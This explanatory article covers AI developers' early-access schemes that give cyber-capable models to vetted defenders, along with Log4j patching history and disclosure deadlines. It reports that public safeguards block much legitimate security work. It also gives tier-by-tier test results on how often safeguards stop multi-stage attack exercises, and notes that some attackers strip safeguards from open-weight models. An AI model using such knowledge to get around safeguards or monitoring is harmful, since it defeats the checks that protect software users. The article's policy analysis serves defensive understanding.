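# Coalitions given early access to AI models to secure critical software before wider release

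## Software flaws, patches and why an AI model was withheld

An early-access coalition is a group of organisations that an artificial intelligence (AI) developer selects to use a restricted model for defence before others can. The model can find weaknesses in software and work out how to attack them. Members use it to repair their own programs, and programs that many others depend on, while attackers still lack a comparable tool. The best-documented example is Project Glasswing, which the American AI company Anthropic announced on 7 April 2026. How much a coalition can achieve depends on how software flaws arise and how repairs reach the machines that need them.

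A vulnerability is a flaw in software that lets someone do what its owner did not permit, such as reading private data or taking over a machine. Most programming mistakes are not vulnerabilities. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities*, a technical post by Anthropic's researchers (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), describes a numerical mistake introduced in 2003 into FFmpeg, a free program that many services use to process video. The mistake became a vulnerability only in 2010, when FFmpeg's developers reorganised the code around it. An exploit is a working method or program that uses a vulnerability to cause harm. Someone who knows of a vulnerability may not have an exploit for it, and Carlini and colleagues thought the FFmpeg flaw would be hard to turn into one.

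A patch is a change to software that removes a vulnerability, and it protects users only once they install it. The maintainer, the person or team in charge of a piece of software, is responsible for writing its patches. In open-source software, where anyone may read and reuse the code, the maintainer is often an unpaid volunteer.

### The life of one flaw

Log4j is an open-source component that records, or logs, what a program is doing. It is free and simple to use, so developers built it into thousands of other software packages. Volunteers maintain it under the Apache Software Foundation, a non-profit. In late 2021 it needed one of the largest emergency repairs in computing history. The Cyber Safety Review Board, a panel the US government had set up to study major incidents, reconstructed what happened in its *Review of the December 2021 Log4j Event* (2022).

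The flaw entered in July 2013. Someone outside the core team asked for a new feature and supplied the code for it, and the maintainers reviewed and accepted that code on 18 July. They missed a consequence of it: an outsider able to influence what a program wrote in its log could make the machine run code of the outsider's choosing. For the next eight years Log4j carried a zero-day, which is a vulnerability that its maker does not know of or has not yet repaired. (Statistics on attacks use the word more narrowly, for a vulnerability that someone attacked before its public disclosure.)

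On 24 November 2021, a security engineer at Alibaba, the Chinese technology company, emailed the foundation a description of the flaw and a demonstration that it could be exploited. The engineer was following coordinated vulnerability disclosure, the practice of reporting a flaw privately to the software's maker and publishing it once it is fixed or a deadline passes. People who know of a flaw often also agree to an embargo, a period in which they keep it secret. The foundation judged an embargo impractical for such a widely used component.

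Its maintainers worked on the fix in public, as open-source projects usually do. They were discussing it on public pages by 29 November, added it to the public code on 5 December and labelled a trial version the next day, all without warning users. On 9 December a Chinese security company posted a partly obscured picture of an exploit on WeChat, a messaging service. The Board suspected that someone had found the flaw by studying the trial version, but could not verify this. Reports of attacks were now appearing on Twitter, so the foundation released the patch ahead of schedule on 10 December. The same day it published the flaw's CVE record, which gives a disclosed vulnerability a standard identifier, in this case CVE-2021-44228. US government analysts scored its severity at 10 out of 10.

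### Two periods of exposure

Log4j's users first spent more than eight years exposed to a flaw that had no patch. The danger was probably smaller than that suggests, because a flaw nobody knows about is hard to attack. The Board reviewed classified and public material and found no confirmed use of the flaw by hostile groups before 9 December 2021. Some activity from 1 December onwards looked like tests of the Alibaba engineer's demonstration.

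The second period of exposure begins when the patch is released and ends for each user when they install it. Carlini and colleagues use the common term N-day for a vulnerability that is known but not yet widely patched. By then attackers know about it too, and the patch shows them which part of the code to examine. One company saw a jump in scanning for vulnerable machines less than two hours after the Log4j flaw became public. Five days later, the internet company Cloudflare was counting 400 attempted attacks a second, though investigators had trouble telling criminals from researchers checking for the flaw.

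A more recent flaw, in the popular website-building toolkit React, came under attack just as quickly. According to the security company Tenable, a researcher reported it on 29 November 2025 and React's developers disclosed it on 3 December. Rapid7's *React2Shell (CVE-2025-55182)* (2025) records that a working exploit was circulating the next day, and that the US cybersecurity agency CISA added the flaw to its list of those under attack on 5 December. A company that installs updates once a month would typically still have been vulnerable by then.

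Installing the Log4j fix took so long mainly because many organisations did not know they had Log4j. A bank might buy an accounting program whose supplier built it from ready-made packages, one of which includes Log4j. The bank may never have heard of Log4j, and it often has to wait for the supplier to issue its own update. Thousands of packages were involved, so a mistake in one volunteer project became a problem for nearly every organisation with a network. There was no list of Log4j users to warn. One US cabinet department told the Board it had spent 33,000 hours protecting its own systems. Researchers meanwhile kept finding flaws in Log4j, and the maintainers issued three more updates before the end of the year, so some teams had to start again.

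The Board concluded that vulnerable copies would stay in use for perhaps a decade or longer. It was somewhat surprised to find that there had been fewer attacks than many experts had predicted, but cautioned that nobody collects authoritative figures on them.

Later data fit the forecast of a long tail. Developers downloaded Log4j nearly 300 million times in 2025, and about 13% of those downloads still contained the flaw, according to Sonatype's *Exploring Unnecessary Risk*. The figure is a rough guide to the danger, because Sonatype sells security tools and a download is not the same as a machine open to attack. It is better evidence of developers' habits, since safe versions had been available for almost four years. Infosecurity Magazine's *Log4Shell Downloaded 40 Million Times in 2025* (2025) reports Sonatype's distinction between "unfixed risk", where no patch ever appears, and "corrosive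 risk", where a patch exists but users do not move to it. By Sonatype's count, corrosive risk is far more common. About 95% of the vulnerable components that developers downloaded already had a safer version, and only around 0.5% had no fix.

The software industry tries to allow for the delay by holding back details of flaws. By convention, finders publish a flaw 90 days after discovering it, or about 45 days after a patch if one comes sooner. In its first update on Project Glasswing, Anthropic explained that this gives users time to update their software.

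Counts of repaired flaws can be misleading. Anthropic (2026) publicly tracks the flaws that its models find in open-source software. It counts a flaw as patched once the maintainer has released a fix, but warns that users may not have installed it widely. CVE records are also an incomplete count of repaired flaws, because some maintainers release a fix without publishing any notice.

### The announcement of 7 April 2026

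Claude Mythos Preview is a general-purpose language model, a system that reads and writes text and computer code. Anthropic's staff began using an early version on 24 February 2026. Outsiders learned of it in March, when Anthropic accidentally exposed a draft blog post that described the model as far ahead of any other in cyber capabilities (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic is giving companies ... access to its unreleased Claude Mythos model*, Fortune). Shares in several security companies fell 5% to 11% on the news.

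On 7 April, Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) formally announced the model and the decision not to make it generally available. Eleven outside organisations, including Apple, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, would use it for defensive work, as would more than 40 others that build or maintain critical software. Many of the partners had already had access to it for several weeks.

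Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), which describes the model's abilities and the tests the company ran, attributes the decision to withhold the model "largely" to its security skills. Those skills can be used to find and fix vulnerabilities, but equally to design ways to exploit them. Six weeks later, Anthropic researchers Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits* that they had worried most in testing about the model's ability to turn individual vulnerabilities into building blocks and then assemble those into a complete attack. Anthropic's previous best model had been much better at finding flaws than at using them.

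Anthropic had not set out to give the model these skills. Carlini and colleagues reported that they emerged from general improvements in coding, reasoning and autonomous work, and that the same improvements make the model better at patching. If so, a developer cannot easily keep the defensive skills and remove the dangerous ones, and any rival whose models improve at programming should develop similar capabilities. Anthropic itself wrote that "it will not be long before such capabilities proliferate", possibly to people with no commitment to using them safely. It called Project Glasswing an urgent attempt to put them to defensive use first.

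No rule required Anthropic to withhold the model. The company's Responsible Scaling Policy sets out the precautions it takes as its models grow more dangerous, but Anthropic states in a footnote to the system card that the decision did not stem from this policy. Under the policy, it considered the risks from chemical and biological weapons, misaligned models and the automation of research, and judged the danger of catastrophe from them to be low.

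Outsiders could check only part of the case for withholding the model. Anthropic claimed to have found thousands of serious vulnerabilities, including some in every major operating system and web browser, and described three that maintainers had already patched. These were the FFmpeg flaw, a flaw in the operating system OpenBSD that let a stranger crash a machine remotely, and a combination of flaws in Linux that gave an ordinary user complete control. But more than 99% of the vulnerabilities the model had found were still unpatched, so Anthropic could not responsibly publish the details, and Carlini and colleagues conceded that this made some of their claims difficult to verify. The strongest outside support came from the British government's AI Security Institute, which ran its own tests and found the model a step up from earlier ones. OODA Loop's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's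 cyber capabilities* reproduces the institute's summary.

Gizmodo raised the suspicion that AI companies talk up a model's danger to advertise its power, and recalled that in 2019 OpenAI had deemed GPT-2 too dangerous to release. GPT-2 turned out to be harmless. The blogger thezvi, in *Claude Mythos*, accepted the precedent but thought the cases were different. OpenAI had held GPT-2 back out of general caution, without knowing what it might do, whereas Anthropic could point to a specific harm, a supply of exploits for nearly all the world's software. The British tests support thezvi's view of the model's abilities, but they don't show why Anthropic withheld it, and a company may well hold back a dangerous product and also enjoy the publicity.

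### What "before release" means

The coalitions' members mostly look for flaws in software that is already widely used, whereas ordinary pre-release testing looks for faults in a product before customers get it. The code they search is often old; the OpenBSD flaw had been there for 27 years. The partners were preparing for the release of other models, since Anthropic had no plans to release Mythos Preview itself. Carlini and colleagues wrote that defenders should start work "before models with similar capabilities become broadly available". Until then, defenders have a capability that attackers lack.

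Nobody could know in April how long the head start would last. Anthropic expected that securing the world's systems might take years and that AI would advance substantially within months, so the work might not be finished in time. The head start also affects the two periods of exposure differently. A member that finds and patches a zero-day ends the first period. The second then begins for everyone who uses the software, most of them outside the coalition, and lasts until they install the patch.

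Access to these models has already changed. *Behold Mythos!* describes how, by June 2026, Anthropic had offered a successor, Claude Mythos 5, initially to selected partners and sold a version with extra safeguards, Claude Fable 5, to the public. In September it followed these with Claude Mythos 5.1 and Claude Fable 5.1, which it rated as having the strongest overall cyber capabilities of any models it had released. On 6 October the company announced that Glasswing's members would move into the "Specialized Access" tier of a larger scheme, to which security professionals can apply.

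Anthropic acted as convenor at each of these steps, meaning that it ran the coalition and decided whom to admit. In April it suggested that an independent organisation of companies and public bodies might eventually be a better home for the work. Having a private company in this role raises questions about how such groups are run, how they compare with the older practice of private reports and embargoes, and whom they answer to.

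## How the coalitions are organised

The convenor of an early-access coalition, so far always the company that made the model, makes the decisions. It chooses the members, sets the security conditions they must meet, and specifies the tasks for which they may use the model. It also decides whether to charge them for access, monitors their use of the model, and can remove them.

Members govern a chartered consortium by adopting a founding document, appointing or electing a board, and voting on matters such as whom to admit and how to spend the money. A founding company would need the other members' agreement to change the consortium's rules.

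From what is public, Project Glasswing looks like a set of similar contracts with one supplier, Anthropic, rather than a consortium in this sense. Anthropic called it an "initiative" and the participants "partners", but the announcement mentions no charter, board or legal entity other than Anthropic. Most of the commitments are between Anthropic and each partner. Anthropic supplies the model and the credits to run it, and the partner uses them for defence. Partners owe one another little beyond sharing information and best practices "to the extent they're able". Anthropic's public pages do not include the agreements that partners signed, so outsiders cannot check the terms on liability, confidentiality or length of access.

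### Glasswing's members and terms

The outside launch partners were Amazon Web Services, Apple, Broadcom, Cisco, CrowdStrike, Google, JPMorganChase, the Linux Foundation, Microsoft, NVIDIA and Palo Alto Networks. Most supply technology that other companies build on, such as operating systems, chips, network equipment and cloud computing. CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks sell security products. JPMorganChase was the only bank and the Linux Foundation the only non-profit.

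Anthropic allowed 40 or more further organisations, which the announcement did not name, to scan their own code and open-source code. Open-source maintainers could apply for access through a separate Anthropic scheme.

Anthropic expected members to look for flaws in their own code, test finished programs without seeing the source code, secure the computers on their networks, and run penetration tests, which are authorised attacks on a system to find its weaknesses. Because penetration testing is close to what an attacker does, a convenor cannot simply permit defence and forbid offence. Many of the later rules therefore concern who may do such borderline work.

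Members paid little or nothing for the first months because Anthropic committed up to $100 million in usage credits to cover "substantial usage" during what it called a research preview. After that, they would pay $25 per million tokens the model reads and $125 per million it writes (a token is a short word or part of a longer one). They could buy access directly or through the cloud services of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which were all launch partners.

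Anthropic did not say how it would divide the credits. An even split would give the first 50 or so members about $2 million each, or the 200 or so members in June about $500,000 each. The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI opens GPT-6 Cyber to Daybreak Red customers*, citing TechCrunch, says a later OpenAI search of the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system, cost $1.2 million. The search covered 948 potential flaws and included preparing patches, at nearly $1,300 a flaw. The comparison is rough because OpenAI used a different model with different prices, but it suggests that the credits would pay for serious work at each member and would not last a large company for years.

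The largest expansion came on 2 June, when Anthropic extended access to about 150 new organisations based in more than 15 countries (*Expanding Project Glasswing*, 2026). They included suppliers of power, water, healthcare, communications and hardware, industries with few members in the first group. Many were vendors, meaning companies or non-profits whose code many other organisations rely on. Each had to meet Anthropic's security requirements, which the announcement did not list, before it could use the model.

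Anthropic also gave a rough criterion for admission. It wrote that a successful attack on any of the new partners' code could be catastrophic. It estimated that for most of them a major attack could affect more than 100 million people, but did not publish the calculation. The figure shows the kind of organisation Anthropic was looking for, but a rejected applicant could not have used it to contest the decision.

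Anthropic did not name the new members. CyberScoop's *Anthropic expanding access to Project Glasswing* reported, citing unnamed sources, that they included the cloud security company Netskope and the data management company Rubrik. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026) relayed a Financial Times report that NATO and ENISA, the European Union's cybersecurity agency, had also received access. A week after the expansion, Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) reported that organisations had spent two months lobbying Anthropic to let them in. Such lobbying is to be expected, since Anthropic alone decides who joins and has published no procedure for joining.

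Members could also lose access to a model they relied on, without having broken any rule or having any say in the decision. On 12 June a White House directive barred foreign nationals from using Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5, and Anthropic responded by pausing both models for everyone, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic’s AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers* (2026).

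By August, Mythos 5 was available again and had replaced Mythos Preview in Glasswing. In *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026), Anthropic explained a new way to reach people outside the group. The company reasoned that the risk is greatest when users can instruct the model directly, because a malicious user can try to steer it towards an attack, and that someone who receives only a finished product, such as a suggested patch, has much less opportunity for misuse. Anthropic therefore let business customers run Mythos 5 inside Claude Security, a tool that scans a customer's own code, and began working with security companies to build the model into their products. These customers get some of the benefit of Mythos without joining a coalition.

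### The change of 6 October 2026

Anthropic had meanwhile been running a second scheme, the Cyber Verification Program. The safeguards on its public models block most security work, including much that is legitimate, and in April it promised that affected professionals would be able to apply to have them relaxed. The program had one level of access, which gave vetted teams fewer blocks on the Opus and Sonnet models. These models are less capable than Mythos at security tasks. Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) recounts that for six months, organisations securing the most critical software gained access through Glasswing, and other professionals through verification.

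On 6 October Anthropic merged the two under the Cyber Verification Program's name. The new version has three tiers, all of which include Mythos. In April Anthropic had withheld the model itself from nearly everyone. Now a volunteer who maintains an open-source project can apply to use its successor, and the tier determines which tasks the safeguards allow. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*, a help page for applicants, gives the current rules.

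**Defense Access** is the broadest tier. It covers investigating incidents, analysing malicious software, and confirming suspected vulnerabilities. Individuals and organisations can apply, and there is no default limit on the number of users. An individual needs a government identity document and may have to take a live photograph. An organisation gives its registration details and describes its security work. Anthropic aims to decide on applications within two days. Organisations must use multi-factor authentication, which requires more than a password to log in. They must also replace their API keys, the codes their programs use to access the model, at least every seven days. From 15 December 2026, Anthropic requires phishing-resistant authentication and no longer accepts long-lived keys in this tier.

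**Red Team Access** adds authorised penetration testing and exploit development. Only organisations can apply, for up to 75 users, and they must show that the team's work is attacking systems with permission. A testing firm can show this with a recent credit on a CVE record or a recognised accreditation. A smaller firm without either needs, among other things, at least two testers with professional certificates and proof of recent work. A company's internal team must show that the company runs a proper security programme and confirm that someone with authority over each system approves each test in advance. Background checks, company-controlled devices and limits on outgoing network traffic are compulsory. Decisions are meant to take two weeks, but high demand has slowed reviews.

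**Specialized Access** has the fewest blocks and allows up to 25 users. It is for teams authorised to test systems such as power grids, flight operating systems and the networks banks use to pay one another. Applicants must explain what they cannot do with Red Team Access. Anthropic reviews each applicant in depth with the US government and sets no target date. Running critical infrastructure is not enough to qualify, and Anthropic directs most of these operators to Defense Access.

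The difference between the tiers is large in practice. Help Net Security's *Anthropic loosens Claude’s cyber restrictions for verified defenders* (2026) reports a test in which Anthropic ran Claude Opus 5.5 five times on each of ten challenges that required planning and carrying out a multi-stage attack. With the ordinary public safeguards, all 50 attempts ended at the first instruction. Under Defense Access, the safeguards intervened in 46 attempts, and the other four succeeded. Under Red Team Access, they never intervened, and the model completed 34. The results show how much of the model's attacking ability Anthropic makes available only after the second application, but because the exercises were offensive, they are weak evidence of how often Defense Access interrupts ordinary defensive work.

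Anthropic requires members to let it retain their data so that it can monitor for misuse. This may be uncomfortable for a company submitting its private source code and a list of the vulnerabilities in it. Organisations that already have an exemption for Mythos or Fable models may keep it for internal work. Anthropic has also promised a system that would let eligible companies store the data in cloud infrastructure they control. Amazon's Bedrock service does not yet support human review of automated warnings, so only exempt organisations can use the programme there.

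By default, a member may work only on its own code, products and infrastructure, or take part in independent research that follows the usual disclosure practices. A security firm that wants to use the model for clients needs separate approval for each service. Anthropic accepts services in which the firm's staff operate the model and clients see only reviewed results, but does not yet accept products that let clients instruct the model themselves. Selling such access without approval is grounds for removal.

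The help page gives Anthropic "sole discretion" to reduce or end a member's access if it sees a breach of its policies. This ties removal to a breach, but Anthropic writes the policies, watches for violations and judges whether one has occurred, and the page describes no outside appeal. An unsuccessful applicant can reapply after seven days, preferably with better evidence.

Glasswing's members moved into Specialized Access without needing new approval for the models they were already using, Help Net Security reports. They are an odd fit for the tier because Anthropic admitted most of them on the grounds that many people depend on their code, whereas the tier's written criteria concern permission to attack critical systems. A browser maker with excellent reasons to scan its own code might well not qualify if it applied today. The limit of twenty-five users would also be tight for a company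 with as many engineers as Microsoft or Google. Most likely, Anthropic wanted to preserve the freedom its first partners already had and put them in the tier that came closest to it.

### OpenAI: Trusted Access and Daybreak

OpenAI's scheme, Trusted Access for Cyber, is older than Glasswing. OpenAI launched it in February 2026 and widened it in April alongside GPT-5.4-Cyber, a model that refuses fewer legitimate security requests, according to VPNCentral's *OpenAI expands cyber defense program with GPT-5.4-Cyber access for trusted organizations*. By June OpenAI was describing Trusted Access as "the governance model for OpenAI Daybreak", its wider set of security products. Here "governance" means OpenAI's procedure for vetting customers, which gives them no part in governing. TechRadar's *OpenAI extends 'Daybreak' security project and reveals new cyber model* lists Daybreak's other parts,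 including a tool for finding and patching flaws and a programme that lets companies such as Cloudflare and Cisco put OpenAI's models into their own products.

On 10 August OpenAI divided the scheme into two tiers. Daybreak Blue is for most defenders and covers work such as reviewing code, analysing malicious software and checking patches. Daybreak Red is for authorised attack testing and advanced vulnerability research. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) explains that a filter outside the model may block a request, or the model may refuse it because of its training. At the time, Blue removed the filter from OpenAI's general-purpose models. Red also gave access to GPT-5.6-Cyber, which OpenAI had trained to refuse less often.

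OpenAI measured the effect with a set of requests for advanced attack techniques. Its general model, GPT-5.6 Sol, complied with 1.5% of them under normal safeguards and 2.0% with Blue access. GPT-5.6-Cyber complied with 95.0%. Like Anthropic's test, this one used offensive requests, so the half-point difference understates what Blue access adds for a user who only wants help reviewing code. Still, OpenAI and Anthropic seem to have set nearly the same limits on their lower tiers, which open up defensive work but very little offensive work.

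OpenAI handled GPT-6 Astra, its flagship model, differently. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reports that the company delayed Astra in August after the model showed critical hacking abilities in safety tests. As it prepared to release Astra in September, OpenAI limited the full security functions to a small group of "alpha testers". Fortune (2026) reported that this group included the US government and companies already in the trusted-access scheme, and that OpenAI declined to name the organisations. A spokesperson described them as responsible for protecting critical infrastructure. This group resembles the first weeks of Glasswing more closely than anything else OpenAI has run.

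OpenAI has since gradually relaxed the restrictions. In November, it offered Astra with fewer refusals only to Red customers and gave Blue customers the same version as the public. It later revised the rules to extend the less restricted version to Blue users whose organisation has Red approval. Older models such as GPT-6 Sol already have reduced refusals under Blue, while the newer GPT-6.2 Astra needs Red. Defenders with Blue access are therefore usually a model or two behind those with Red, so some defenders now get a longer head start than others.

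The next step above Red is GPT-6 Cyber, which OpenAI released on 5 November. Organisations need separate approval to use it, even if they already have Red access. OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Cyber* describes the model as trained to find and validate exploitable vulnerabilities while keeping within the limits researchers set. The software directory TrustList's *GPT-6-Cyber* lists a price of $20 per million tokens read and $100 per million written, slightly below Anthropic's price for Mythos Preview. A directory is not the best authority for a price, but the similarity between the two prices suggests that neither company is selling its restricted model cheaply.

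OpenAI's conditions resemble Anthropic's. The company uses identity checks, monitoring and legal declarations about how the customer will use the model. Individuals can get access to Blue but cannot apply for Red, and they must own a physical security key. The deadline for having a key was first 1 September, but OpenAI later gave existing users until 1 October. Daybreak is for internal work, and products for outside customers go through the partner programme. Approval does not exempt a customer from data retention. OpenAI warns that signing a commercial contract does not guarantee access.

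Some researchers think the lower tier is too weak. The Vanguard USA repeats complaints, first reported by TechCrunch, that Blue's limits leave defenders worse off than attackers who remove the safeguards from an open-weight model, which anyone can download and alter. The complaint is valid only if such models are capable enough to help with the attack in question. If they are, a refusal by OpenAI slows the defender without affecting the attacker.

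### Google's Fairwind Program

Google followed on 21 July, when Google DeepMind (2026) announced a pilot for governments and trusted partners. They would get access to a security model called Gemini 3.5 Flash Cyber through CodeMender, Google's tool for finding and repairing flaws. Two days later, TechRepublic's *Google Holds Back Gemini 3.5 Flash Cyber as CodeMender Enters Preview* (2026) noted that Google had published neither prices nor selection criteria.

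The Fairwind Program followed on 2 September with a newer model, Gemini 3.8 Flash Cyber. Flynn (2026), Google's vice-president for security and privacy, announced it in *Proactive cyber defense for governments and enterprises* and said it had more than 650 partners, about three times as many organisations as Glasswing had in June. Google gave priority to governments, operators of critical infrastructure, and technology companies whose products many others use. Flynn described the model as cheaper to run than the largest general models, which may partly explain why Google could start with so many partners.

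Organisations apply through their Google Cloud account team, and Google DeepMind's *Fairwind Program* refers non-customers to Cloud's sign-up information. Google then checks each applicant's security history and ethical record. Partners may use the model for authorised attack simulation, reverse engineering (working out how a finished program functions) and malware analysis, all for defence or academic research. They may give access only to internal security and testing teams, must track which employees use the model, and may not share or resell access. Google publishes less than its rivals about evidence, user limits and the grounds for removal.

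The table gives the main terms as of around the end of November 2026, except for Glasswing's, which are from April to October. The GPT-6 Cyber price comes from TrustList and the remark on Google's pricing from TechRepublic.

| | Project Glasswing | Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program | OpenAI's Daybreak | Google's Fairwind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Restricted models | Mythos Preview, then Mythos 5 | Mythos, Opus and Sonnet, with blocks that vary by tier | General models with fewer refusals; GPT-5.6 Cyber and GPT-6 Cyber | Gemini 3.8 Flash Cyber |
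| Admission | Anthropic selected about 50 organisations, then about 150 more | Application to one of three tiers | Application to Blue or Red; GPT-6 Cyber needs further approval | Application through a Google Cloud account team |
| Individuals | Maintainers could apply through a separate scheme | Defense Access only | Blue only, with rare exceptions for Red | The scheme is for organisations |
| User limit | No public figure | None by default, 75 or 25, depending on tier | No public figure | Internal security and testing teams only |
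| Security conditions | Required, but not listed in the June notice | Stronger login rules, key replacement and device controls, rising by tier | Identity checks; hardware keys for individuals; stronger verification for Red | Phishing-resistant login, access controls, background checks on organisations |
| Work for customers | No public rule at launch | Separate approval for each service or product | Only through a partner programme | No sharing or resale of access |
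| Price | Up to $100M in shared credits, then $25/$125 per million tokens | A paid plan or API account | $20/$100 per million tokens for GPT-6 Cyber | No public price in July |
| Monitoring | No public detail at launch | Anthropic retains data, with some exemptions | OpenAI monitors use; no automatic exemption from retention | Partners must track employees' use |
| Removal | No public rule at launch | At Anthropic's sole discretion if it sees a breach of policy | No formal procedure on its access pages; use must stay within the approved scope | No public procedure |

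### What remains of the coalition

None of the four schemes gives its members a vote. Three resemble licensing, in that a company publishes conditions, customers apply, and those who pass may use a restricted product for stated purposes. Glasswing was more like a coalition in the spring. Anthropic named its main partners, promised a public report within 90 days, and planned to work with leading security organisations on recommendations for the whole industry. In June it said members were exchanging methods and bringing in third parties to sort through the model's findings.

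The help page for the new programme contains almost nothing of this kind. It covers how an administrator assigns seats and proves the company's identity, and what happens if the company exceeds its limit (all its workspaces lose access until it complies), but it lists no obligations between members. Members may still be cooperating privately. But the merger is fairly strong evidence that Anthropic runs the group, because a consortium would ordinarily put a merger to its members, and Anthropic announced this one as its own decision. I would call the result a licensing scheme whose top tier contains a former coalition.

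An organisation that would have had to lobby Anthropic for access in May can now read the conditions and apply, which makes the tradeoff fair in one respect.

Anthropic suggested in April that an independent body take over the work, but it remains the convenor of the effort that followed. On 8 October, two days after the merger, Anthropic (2026) launched a "Cyber Mission" under its own name, which expands the help on offer. It said that Glasswing's partners had found many vulnerabilities but acknowledged that "we haven’t yet achieved a sufficient reduction in cyber risk". One part of the mission sends models, engineers and threat research to the people who protect power grids, water systems and transport networks. Another offers free scans to open-source projects.

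Members have no votes, but they can turn to another developer. Google and Cisco were both Glasswing launch partners. Google now runs Fairwind, and Cisco also builds on OpenAI's models through Daybreak. A large company that dislikes one developer's terms can apply to the other two, although their conditions are much the same. A volunteer maintainer has fewer choices. Anthropic's Defense Access and OpenAI's Daybreak Blue are open to individuals, but the tiers with the fewest restrictions are not.

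## Coordinated vulnerability disclosure and how early access differs from it

Security researchers withheld details of individual flaws from the public long before any company restricted access to an AI model. A coalition that finds a flaw in someone else's software is customarily expected to report it privately, as the Alibaba engineer did with Log4j. The deadlines used in coordinated vulnerability disclosure (CVD) therefore affect how long many of a coalition's discoveries stay secret.

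### From report to publication

Coordinated vulnerability disclosure begins when a finder, who may be a researcher, a customer or another company, privately reports a flaw to the vendor, meaning whoever makes or maintains the software. The report usually includes evidence that the flaw is real. The vendor reproduces the problem, judges how serious it is, writes and tests a patch, and releases it with a notice to users. Two voluntary international standards describe the vendor's side. ISO/IEC 29147 covers receiving reports and publishing notices, and ISO/IEC 30111 covers investigating and repairing the flaw internally.

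If the vendor does not answer, the finder can turn to a coordinator. The best known is the CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC) at Carnegie Mellon University. According to CERT/CC's *An Overview of the Coordination Process*, its staff try to verify the report and decide whether to take the case. If they take it, they plan to publish 45 days after they first try to contact the vendor, unless they and the finder agree on another date. The vendor or CERT/CC also files the CVE record. The work continues after publication, and CERT/CC's *The CERT® Guide to Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure* includes a section on promoting the deployment of fixes.

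Flaws that affect many vendors are harder to handle. If 20 companies build the same component into their products, the first to release a patch shows attackers where to look in the other 19 companies' products. For such cases, the Forum of Incident Response and Security Teams (FIRST), an international association, publishes guidelines that encourage vendors to prepare their patches together and coordinate publication.

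Someone must then decide whom to include. CERT/CC's *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* allows it to tell anyone it trusts who can contribute to the solution, which can include vendors whose products do not have the flaw, outside experts, CERT/CC's sponsors, and operators of critical infrastructure that it believes to be at risk. By contrast, Project Zero (2019), a Google team that searches widely used products for flaws, refuses by default to share its reports with other affected organisations, because it has seen such sharing lead to leaks, slower patches and inconsistent decisions about whom to include.

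### Why finders set deadlines

A vendor that hears of a flaw privately has some reason to fix it slowly, because the patch takes its engineers' time and delays other features, while its customers suffer much of the damage from an attack. The economists Ashish Arora, Rahul Telang and Hao Xu modelled this mismatch in *Optimal Policy for Software Vulnerability Disclosure* (2008). In simplified form, the vendor picks the patch date t that minimises C(t) + λL(t), where C is the cost of producing a patch by that date, L is the harm to users, and λ is the share of that harm the vendor bears, for example through lost sales. A faster patch costs more, so C falls as t grows, while L rises. The best date for society minimises C(t) + L(t), and the vendor picks a later one because λ is less than one.

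If the finder sets a deadline and will publish the flaw on day T, attacks become more likely after T, so L rises more steeply from then on and the vendor has a reason to finish the patch before T. Publishing at once would leave users exposed while the vendor wrote the patch. The best choice of T depends on how quickly vendors can work and how likely attackers are to find the flaw themselves before that day. In a later study of actual patches, Arora, Telang and other colleagues found that disclosure made vendors release patches sooner.

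Project Zero reached a similar view from experience. Its researchers had spent more than a decade letting vendors choose the publication date, but many fixes took over six months and some never came. The team then adopted a 90-day disclosure deadline, and later allowed up to 14 days' grace if a patch was nearly ready. Apart from these grace periods, it extended deadlines in 10 of 2,103 cases. By July 2025, it had set the 90-day deadline for 2,131 flaws and had published 95 of them without a patch. One vendor responded 40% faster over seven years, and another doubled the frequency of its security updates. Some of this improvement might have happened anyway. Project Zero acknowledges that some vendors fix its reports ahead of others that carry no deadline, so part of the gain may have come from delaying other repairs.

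Project Zero defended publishing unpatched flaws by arguing that its reports usually describe only one part of an attack, and that anyone skilled enough to build the rest could find other flaws without help. This argument was more persuasive when building the rest took scarce human skill. A model that can turn individual flaws into a complete attack makes publishing an unpatched flaw more dangerous, but it also makes secrecy less useful, since an attacker with such a model may find the flaw anyway.

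### The deadlines now in force

Since October 2000, CERT/CC's policy has been to publish vulnerabilities 45 days after they are reported, whether or not a patch exists. It may publish sooner if attackers are already using the flaw, or later if the fix requires changing a technical standard. It considers 45 days "a pretty tough deadline" for a large organisation and doubts that a shorter one would help.

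Until 13 November 2026, Google's Project Zero gave vendors 90 days to patch a flaw and, if they met the deadline, waited another 30 days before publishing details so that users could install the patch. In *Policy and Disclosure*, Silvanovich (2026) announced that the team would drop the second period and publish 90 days after reporting a flaw, whether or not it had been patched. The deadline falls to 60 days on 2 February 2027 and 30 days on 3 January 2028. She argued that attackers can now work out a flaw from its patch almost immediately, so the extra wait gives users "a false sense of secrecy". The team also made the change because it now finds several flaws a week in products where it once found a few a year, and can no longer negotiate with vendors over whether each one counts as fixed.

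Anthropic announced its own change three days later in *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026). The deadline remains 90 days for flaws it reports before 1 January 2027. For later reports, its *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities* sets 30 days for critical and high-severity flaws and 45 days for all others. Once a patch is available, the company will generally wait 30 days before publishing full technical details. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic Cuts Disclosure Deadline to 30 Days For Serious Bugs*, this wait was previously 45 days, and Anthropic is giving maintainers 30 more days for serious flaws already past the old deadline.

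The new policy has many exceptions. A maintainer who is making progress can ask for 14 more days. If attackers are already using the flaw, the target drops to seven days, with a possible seven more. Anthropic may adjust the dates for an unusually complex repair, and says it will work out a timetable with vendors of software that is hard to update, such as that used in critical infrastructure. If the same kind of flaw affects many projects, it aims to notify and help every maintainer before publishing. It also usually accepts the maintainer's severity rating, so a maintainer who rates a flaw as medium rather than high gains 15 days.

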